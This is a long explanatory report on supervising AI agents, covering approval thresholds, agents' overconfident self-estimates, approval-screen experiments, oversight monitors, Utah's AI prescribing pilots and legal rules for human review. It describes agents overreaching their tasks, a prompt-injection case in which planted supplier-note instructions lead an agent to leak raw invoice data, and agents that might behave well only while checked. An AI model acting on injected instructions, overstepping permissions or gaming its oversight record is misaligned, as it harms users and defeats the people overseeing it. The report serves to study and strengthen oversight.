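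Time is the wrong measure for irreversible harm. Under this model, a very reliable billing agent might need only one check at the end, but by then the refunds would have gone out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Until then, a team could use d × p × L to decide which irreversible actions need approval, and the time model for the reversible work in between.

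### Simple rules for escalation

Most teams won't estimate every quantity for every action. They can use simple rules that call for a person when the agent's confidence is low, when an action is irreversible, or when a payment exceeds a limit. Each rule estimates only part of the formula:

| Call a person when | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is low | p, the chance of harm | Misses mistakes the agent is confident about |
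| The action is irreversible | L, the loss | Treats a note to a colleague like an email to every customer |
| The payment exceeds a limit | L, in money | Misses other kinds of harm, and many small payments |

None of them takes account of whether the reviewer is likely to catch the problem.

The formula can also set a spending limit: if a wrong payment loses its full amount, approval is worthwhile for payments above c ÷ (d × p). Suppose each stop costs $5 (c), a manager catches 60% of wrong refunds (d), and 4% of refunds are wrong (p). The limit is then about $208. Reviewing a $15 refund separately would prevent only 36 cents of loss on average, but reviewing 1,000 of them as a list would prevent about $360, for perhaps $50 of the manager's time. This is another reason to limit total spending as well as each payment.

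To stop before irreversible actions, the software has to recognise which tools can cause them. Yan tested a language model that reads a tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. In a simulation where users had banned one kind of action, software using these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence labels to a person reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%.

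Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these rates may be worse than in ordinary use. They still suggest that a person should check the list of irreversible tools before the agent uses them. Even a correct label describes only what a tool can do. The same command tool can list files or delete them, so the rule may also have to depend on the particular call.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

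*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky to let an agent continue whenever it reports, for example, at least a 70% chance of success. In the study, agents attempted 100 difficult coding tasks. Another agent built on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
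|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column shows how well the estimates distinguished a successful result from a failed one, with one of each picked at random. The scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the estimates barely distinguished the two. With ordinary review, 72% of the estimates for failed results were 70% or higher, and those failures would have skipped human review under the company's rule. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut this to 45%, but cost a little over twice as much.

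A sudden loss of confidence during the task wasn't a useful warning of failure either. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, but by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail.

Newer models may judge themselves better than these older ones, but later studies also found overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' average confidence was 77%, while 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence was still 65%.

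Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. If an agent has been right 40% of the time when it reported 80% confidence, the harness can treat a reported 80% as 40%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) and *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) both conclude that confidence can help rank cases by risk, but that the raw number isn't a reliable probability. *EmbodiedMonitor*, which tested eight models on physical tasks, suggests using corrected confidence to decide when to call a person.

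However, the correction can't make the ranking more informative. Suppose a company sends a reviewer the 20% of results with the lowest confidence estimates. With GPT-5.2 Codex's score of 58%, those results would include about 23% of the failures, assuming that the estimates for successes and failures follow similar bell curves. A random 20% of results would include 20% of the failures on average.

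Incentives may make an agent's confidence reports less informative. *The Confidence Game* (2026) compared the confidence a model reported on multiple-choice maths questions when it was asked directly with the confidence it reported in a game about delegation. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, from 9.6 percentage points to 19.2. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time when the model was asked directly, but 74% of the time in the game. An agent whose training rewards finishing without interruption could face a similar incentive, although the study didn't test that.

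It is therefore safest to use an agent's confidence only to add stops. Low confidence can be a reason to ask a person about an action that would normally go ahead, but high confidence shouldn't let the agent skip approval for a large or irreversible one.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also settle some decisions before the agent starts, when they aren't busy with other work. Yan tested whether this improves protection by comparing three groups that supervised the same actions. One was the group that approved every action in the simulated day described earlier.

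In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. In the third group, people set a rule before the day began for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

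| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action, after statistical adjustment. Their gap with the remaining group was smaller and could be due to chance. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions go ahead.

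Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for them to make during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Only 15 overreaching actions ran because of an "allow" rule.

People didn't always follow their own earlier views, either. Before the simulation, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some example actions. In 56 cases, an overreaching action to which a participant had answered "never" later came to them for approval under their own rules. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

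Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in this experiment, which complicates the argument about fatigue. The group that wrote rules answered about seven fewer prompts than the group that reviewed every action, yet approved a larger share of the agent's overreaching actions. Perhaps choosing "ask" in their rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish the reason. The session was also short, so it provides little evidence about how someone would respond to their fiftieth prompt.

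Yan assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The result was similar among the original participants, with a gap of 25 points. But nobody risked real money or data, and the groups differed in more than who wrote the rules. The experiment therefore shows only that this version of advance rules worked badly.

The four categories were very broad. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". In the other categories, a "never" rule could block useful work. Across all four, "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones.

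Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient, amount or purpose. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, an interface could offer to allow those automatically, while still asking about new recipients. Before a user chooses an "ask" rule, the interface could also show how often it is likely to interrupt them. In the billing job, the manager could write "refund only the card that made the payment, and never more than the original charge". The harness can enforce that rule on every refund without asking anyone.

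## What must reviewers see to judge an action properly?

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and the agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already allowed the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer could study that request carefully and still approve it, because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

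*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses this example to explain what it calls a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Tying the approval to the exact action doesn't help in the invoice example, because the agent sends exactly the file the user approved.

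Wang and colleagues found that most products still prompt reviewers about one command or call at a time. The research system IsolateGPT groups related actions into one decision, but mainly to reduce the number of prompts.

### Four approval screens

The same paper reports an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four approval screens. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The requests came from workflows of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing.

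| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | All that, the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
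| Combined consequence | The same facts as the full log, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while decisions took twice as long. Most of the improvement, 22.5 points, came from giving people more information. The last screen contained only facts already in the full log, so the remaining 8.3 points came from organising them. This second effect is uncertain because, after statistical adjustment, the 95% interval around the 7.9-point reduction runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

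Some of the short descriptions in the conventional prompt probably contained a clue to the cumulative violations, which made up 80 of the 120 unsafe requests on each screen. If these violations had looked just like harmless requests, people would have approved about 73 of them, but they approved only 66 unsafe requests in total.

Besides taking 17 seconds longer, the fullest screen led people to refuse more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% with the conventional prompt. The difference is only seven requests out of 120, so it could be due to chance. For a reviewer who costs $90 an hour, the extra time comes to 42 cents per request. If each wrong refusal wastes $50 of work, the additional refusals cost about $2.90 per request. With one harmful request in a thousand, the fullest screen would then pay for itself only if a harmful action cost about $11,000 or more. This makes it a good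 choice for a list of refunds but a poor one for routine file edits.

These rates may not hold in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Sessions in this experiment also lasted only about 20 minutes, and a longer screen gives a tired reviewer more to skip.

### The four principles, and where the summary comes from

The fourth screen follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
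- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the software's own record, not from the agent's description.
- **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and missing evidence appears as missing.

In the invoice example, the reviewer sees the user's restriction quoted on the screen, followed by a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement isn't labeled as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. It should also specify whether the agent copied the rows or added them up, because a proper file of totals would come from raw invoice rows too.

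The experiment tested the four principles together, so it can't show which of them helped. It did reveal a weakness with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the full log and the combined statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passes through three files on its way out, and the paper suggests a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

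The volunteers received correct statements, but a working product would have to generate them. The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects. When the agent creates a file, the monitor marks the file as derived from everything that went into it. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. The share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86% to 64% when part of the record was missing.

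A reviewer who trusts the summary may approve the violations that the monitor misses. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete summary on this screen, and the paper calls for such a test.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks, blocking reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for another. But each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Clear violations may therefore not need a reviewer. The paper suggests sending people the "unknown" cases instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

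### Checking an agent's finished work

Reviewers face a similar problem when they decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how people use the trace of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The trace records the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

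In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results with the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

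The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Written answer with links to the evidence | 52% | 5 minutes |
| Checklist of the task's requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9 minutes |

Each percentage comes from only 23 judgments, and each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The times include thinking aloud.

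For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

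People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display instead of 271, although a difference of that size could be chance in such a small study. People who missed an error were more confident that they were right with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. This is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague or hold the work back, and so more likely to let the mistake through.

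Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the design's prominent green ticks encouraged that confidence. A tick marked each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. The researchers created the summaries by hand, so automatically generated ones could contain further mistakes.

### Why sensible-looking steps mislead

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price on the fourth web page. The billing agent's steps would also look reasonable. It reads the payment records, finds pairs of charges, removes any that the company has already refunded and adds up the rest. A reviewer who saw only those steps would not learn that some of the pairs are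 gift subscriptions.

Sensible-looking steps are weak evidence that a result is right, because wrong results usually have them too. Suppose 70% of an agent's results are right, and the steps look sensible for 95% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones. Among results with sensible-looking steps, only about 73% would be right, compared with 70% of all results.

Removing the steps altogether doesn't solve the problem, because participants also used them to find real errors, and some felt lost when the checklist separated the result from the work that produced it. It is probably better to start with what must be true of the result and link each requirement to the step that supports it.

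A trace is also poor at showing what the agent didn't do. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as outputs, changes and logs. A price the agent never found, or a better source it never opened, may leave nothing to observe. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the list of assumptions for this reason, and one preferred the checklist because it was the only summary that showed what the agent couldn't find. The final version marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown.

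### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Narrow attention can make a reviewer miss things that are on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Without knowing what the study was about, 22 people completed eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight by watching a recording of it. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

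Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. They did better when overseeing on ten designs, the same on four and worse on two. The paper's text gives 14 improvements, which doesn't match its results. Each design had only about 11 people in each condition.

The agent may deserve much of the credit. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a person watching, the avoidance rate was 98% on those 11. On the other five it was 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. People did better on these difficult cases with the agent, but they still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Some of the improvement came from people abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, which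 avoids the manipulation but leaves the job undone.

People avoided more manipulations when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported no awareness of a manipulation 66% of the time when overseeing, against 59% when alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 people had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Eight described switching between its written plan and the live page, often missing actions as they switched.

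Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it flagged or ignored. They also suggest placing this information on the page itself instead of in a second panel. These ideas respond to problems they observed, but their experiment didn't test them.

### Warnings need something easy to check

A warning can break a reviewer's concentration on the task, but they still have to work out what is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. With a single notice at the start, people reported something unusual in 8.6% of cases. A constant reminder raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. (The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so these figures are approximate.)

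The alert worked best when people could check the problem quickly. For a badly written cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6% to 40%. For a travel booking with a manipulated price, it rose only from 8% to 15%. People who saw reminders or alerts but missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. A warning should come with the evidence a person needs to check it, and displaying one just for reassurance is risky.

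### A screen for approving the refunds

In the billing job, a manager approves a queue of 1,000 refunds. The screen could contain the following:

| Part of the screen | What the manager would see | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Refund customers who paid twice for the same month | Tested in the four-screen study, but only together with other changes |
| Exact action | 20 refunds of $15 now and 980 tomorrow, each to the card that paid | Fewer unsafe approvals in the same study |
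| Combined consequence | Approval sends out $15,000 and treats any two equal charges on one day as duplicates | Promising, but the gain over a full log is uncertain |
| Both charges side by side | The date, amount and subscription number for each charge | Indirect: alerts helped most when checking was easy |
| Unknowns | 12 customers whose bank disputes the software couldn't check | Microsoft's participants asked for this; no separate test |
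| Cases left out | 85 pairs of charges that nearly matched the rule | Recommended by Tang and colleagues; untested |
| Reversibility | The company can't reliably recover this money | Recommended by Salerno and colleagues; untested |
| Choices | Approve, remove some refunds, reject this list, or reject the rule behind it | Based on the same recommendations; untested |

Showing each customer's two charges side by side gives the manager the best chance of finding the gift subscriptions. If 40 customers bought a second subscription as a gift, each of them will have two charges with different subscription numbers. The software can put those 40 rows at the top so that the manager doesn't miss them among the 960 correct refunds.

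Reviewers also need to see the cases the agent left out, because a list of refunds contains only the customers it selected. If the agent missed someone who paid twice on different days, that customer would not be on the list.

All these facts should come from the payment system and the harness's records, not the agent's summary. The manager should be able to open the records behind any of them. Given the Microsoft results, it would also be sensible to leave out green ticks, at least for anything only the agent has checked.

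Nobody has tested this screen as a whole. The company could easily test it by adding ten wrong refunds to a practice list and counting how many the manager removes. If the manager catches only three, the company should change the screen or the reviewer before paying any real refunds.

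## When can review be relaxed, and when must a person decide?

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health start prescribing acne treatments, under an agreement that reduces physicians' review in stages if the system does well. Patients answer a questionnaire in an app and scan their faces from five angles, and the system then chooses from a short list of topical treatments. It makes one narrow kind of decision, so it is an easier case than an agent that runs hundreds of different commands, but the rules for relaxing review are public and specific.

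### The stages of the Utah pilot

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to 500 patients | 8 weeks | One physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
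| After that | None given | One physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stops", which are cases its rules require it to hand to a person. If it doesn't meet every requirement, it stays at its current stage, however much time has passed.

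ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's and the company's accounts differ from this but match each other on all these points, so their version is probably right.

The middle stage is the most useful part of the design for anyone supervising an agent. The system acts without prior approval, but a physician still reviews every case afterward, so the state learns how the system performs while few patients are exposed. A patient might use the wrong cream for a week before anyone notices. That delay is tolerable for mild acne but would not be for a heart drug.

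The 95% target is not very demanding. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the target mostly tests whether that performance holds up in the pilot. Whether 95% is enough also depends on the decision. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and answered that nobody knows.

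### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check n prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Reviews with no errors | The error rate could still be as high as |
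|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 clean reviews, the system could still be making a mistake in one case in 33. If the next 400 reviews are also clean, that possible rate falls to one in 167.

The rule assumes that the reviews are independent, and an agent's actions often aren't. If the billing agent pays 1,000 refunds under one rule for duplicates, a mistake in the duplicates rule affects every gift subscription on the list. The manager has tested one rule, not 1,000 separate decisions. If the agent writes a new rule for next month's job, a list with no errors this month is little evidence that the job will go well.

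It also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). After 100 reviews with nothing found, the error rate could still be as high as 5% if reviewers catch 60% of errors, or 22% if they catch 13.6%, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands. A long record of approvals from somebody who clicks "yes" without reading is therefore almost no evidence that the agent is safe.

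The Utah pilot allows some disagreement, so it doesn't require a clean record in this sense. If physicians disagree with five prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Agreement is also weaker evidence than correctness. A physician who sees the system's choice first may go along with it, much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually went with the option the agent favoured. Having physicians write their own prescriptions before they see the system's would be a better test.

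### When the record measures the wrong thing

In Utah's longest-running prescribing pilot, which began in October 2025, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Tanner reported in November 2026 that a practitioner still had to authorise every request.

The pilot's original target was 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since changed it to 250 within each group of medications. That is a large improvement, because the lists of permitted drugs in Utah's refill pilots include up to 200 drugs. If 250 error-free prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25, enough to show that its error rate is probably below about 11%. With 250 error-free prescriptions in one group, that limit falls to 1.2%.

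Likewise, a thousand successful file edits by an agent are no evidence that it will change a database correctly, so a company should keep a separate record for each kind of action and use that record to decide when to relax review of it.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised the more basic objection that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and it recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot until there had been further discussion. If a patient's blood tests have changed since the original prescription, a system that checks only whether the patient still takes the drug could follow its rules and still renew the wrong dose. A reviewer looking at the same information would agree with the renewal, so the record would show no error. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, also urged wariness about the pilot and called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory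 playbook".

The state's office says the Board is meant to raise concerns under this arrangement, since it is well placed to notice when there is too little supervision. That is reasonable, but the concerns help only if somebody acts on them. The office now sends new proposals to a working group of the Board and to outside evaluators.

### How much sampling can find

When people review only a sample, they never see most of the errors. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one wrong prescription. The first would take five or six weeks to appear on average.

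Samples are better at showing that something has gone badly wrong. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the next sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error. A company can reasonably use samples to look for a sudden decline in quality, provided it keeps the full record and can go back through it.

Nolla's 10% sample grows with the number of patients. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician would read 100 and, if 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one error. But there would be about ten errors that month, and the physician would probably not see nine of them. Any particular error has a 10% chance of being in the sample, however many prescriptions the system writes. So for the individual patient, the rule that a physician must also review every reported side effect matters more than the sample does.

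### Rare and severe harm

A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would get through its first 100 patients without a serious adverse event 90% of the time, and through 500 about 61% of the time. A system that harmed one in 10,000 would get through 500 without one 95% of the time. Requiring "zero serious adverse events" therefore stops only quite dangerous systems. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious adverse event.

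A company can calculate how much it would lose on average without review if the error rate were as high as its record allows. After 500 independent reviews that found no errors, that rate is 0.6%. The average loss on a $15 refund would then be nine cents, which is less than the cost of a manager's time, so the record justifies no longer reviewing refunds one by one. It is far from enough to justify dropping review of a database change that could do $1 million of damage, where the average loss would be $6,000.

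Utah handles severe harm mainly by restricting what the system can do. It can't prescribe anything patients swallow, including the powerful acne drug isotretinoin. It has to block or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. No pilot may prescribe controlled substances. The office says it becomes less willing to allow a test as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo.

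These limits have an advantage over any record of good behaviour because people can test them directly. An auditor can submit 500 invented cases of pregnant patients in an afternoon and check that the system refuses every one, whereas enough real cases might take months to arrive. A company can test a refund limit or a blocked credential the same way.

### Autonomy that an agent can earn and lose

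The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that people relax approval requirements when an agent has shown it is reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They tell developers to base this decision on performance data instead of setting the agent's level of autonomy once.

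Many people also relax review, but on weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, yet most of them probably don't count errors or know how many they missed. Their growing confidence may or may not reflect how reliable the agent is.

Bengio and colleagues don't say how good a record has to be, so each organisation has to choose its own numbers, as Utah did. They also concede that their principles cover agents that malfunction, are misused or are taken over, but not agents that competently pursue the wrong goals. This gap is especially important for this principle, because an agent that behaved well only while it was being checked would earn its autonomy and then misuse it. The main report warns that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so some of the reviews that make up a record should be ones the agent can't anticipate.

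If good performance earns autonomy, then a change that makes the record out of date should take it away again. Under the Utah agreements, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event stops the system from acting alone. The company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Several companies restored human approval only after an outage or a deletion, when they were also busy repairing the damage. It is easier to agree on the triggers beforehand:

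| What changed | Why the old record no longer applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | The new version makes different mistakes | Rerun old cases with known answers, then approve every important action for a set period |
| Tools or access | The agent can now do damage that it couldn't do before | Require approval for the new tool, and leave the rest alone |
| The kind of task | The record contains nothing like it | Start again from full review for that task |
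| What the agent remembers | Past jobs may have taught it bad habits | Take larger samples, and clear the memory if quality falls |
| A serious incident | The error rate or the possible loss was higher than anyone assumed | Stop the agent from acting alone until someone finds the cause |

The change in the memory row is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone installing anything. Bengio and colleagues cite work from the Shanghai AI Laboratory showing that an agent that learns from its own experience can become less safe after particular incidents.

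Changing the model deserves the most caution. In the prompt-injection tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, attacks on agents with no automated reviewer succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A team using Claude could easily have seen 500 such attacks fail. If it relied on that record when switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 95 of the next 500 would succeed.

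Restoring full review after every upgrade can take a lot of time. Suppose a company reviews 300 independent jobs after each change of model to bring the upper bound down to 1%. At 50 jobs a week, this takes six weeks. If the company changes models every three months, it will spend nearly half the year under full review. It could skip some upgrades or keep the old model for the riskiest actions. It should also make sure the provider can't replace the model without notice, or it won't know when to start counting again.

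### Where the law asks for a person

Some rules require human involvement because of the type of decision, so a perfect record doesn't remove the duty.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU | No fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems once it applies to them | People must be able to oversee, overrule and stop the system |
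| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Human approval at significant checkpoints |
| Utah's pilot agreements | Binding on the company that signs | The review stages and safeguards in the agreement |
| Utah's bill on clinical AI | A draft | A clinician's review of each output, or a special agreement |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can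 demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision, so a human gets involved only after the decision and only if the person asks.

Most of what a coding agent does falls outside this article, because actions like moving a file aren't decisions about people. Paying a $15 refund probably falls outside it too. If the billing agent also closed customers' accounts for suspected fraud, the company would need legal advice before letting it do so alone.

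Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Bengio and colleagues quote its requirement that people can interrupt the system with a "stop" button and can "disregard, override or reverse the output". For most of these systems, people must be able to intervene but don't have to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras to a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

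The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to listed high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A company planning for Article 14 should check the latest amended text for the date that applies to its system.

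**Singapore.** The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action. According to Bengio and colleagues, the authority's framework names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. The framework suits agents much better than either European rule because it concerns individual actions. But it is guidance, so organisations are not legally required to follow it.

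Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for one company and one product, but it can't change the law for everyone. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla for 12 months, requires it to follow the safeguards in its proposal and forbids it to use the exemption for anything else. Any change to the proposal must be in writing and signed by every party. Nolla's terms of service can't disclaim liability for harm to patients.

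Such an agreement does not change federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration must review. A company can therefore meet every target in a state's pilot and still have to satisfy another regulator that never agreed to those targets.

### A reviewer in name only

A company can satisfy a requirement for human review on paper by giving one person 500 decisions an hour. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that human review has a more basic problem than understaffing. Policies that require people to oversee government algorithms assume that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence suggests that they often can't. Requiring a reviewer may then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and leaving the reviewer to take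 the blame.

The law partly answers the question of when a person must decide. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having a bank employee formally sign the refusal isn't enough to avoid the rule. European data protection authorities add in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

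Utah's draft bill is more concrete. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text, which the state posted for comment on 24 November. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft then lists five practices that don't count as meaningful review. All of them have equivalents in the billing job:

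| What doesn't count under the draft | The same thing in the billing job |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample | Reading 50 of the 1,000 refunds |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | Looking through the refunds a month later |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | Checking that the refund script finished without an error message |
| Letting the output go ahead unless someone stops it | A 24-hour hold that pays out if nobody looks |
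| Review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | Approving 1,000 refunds in an hour from a list of names |

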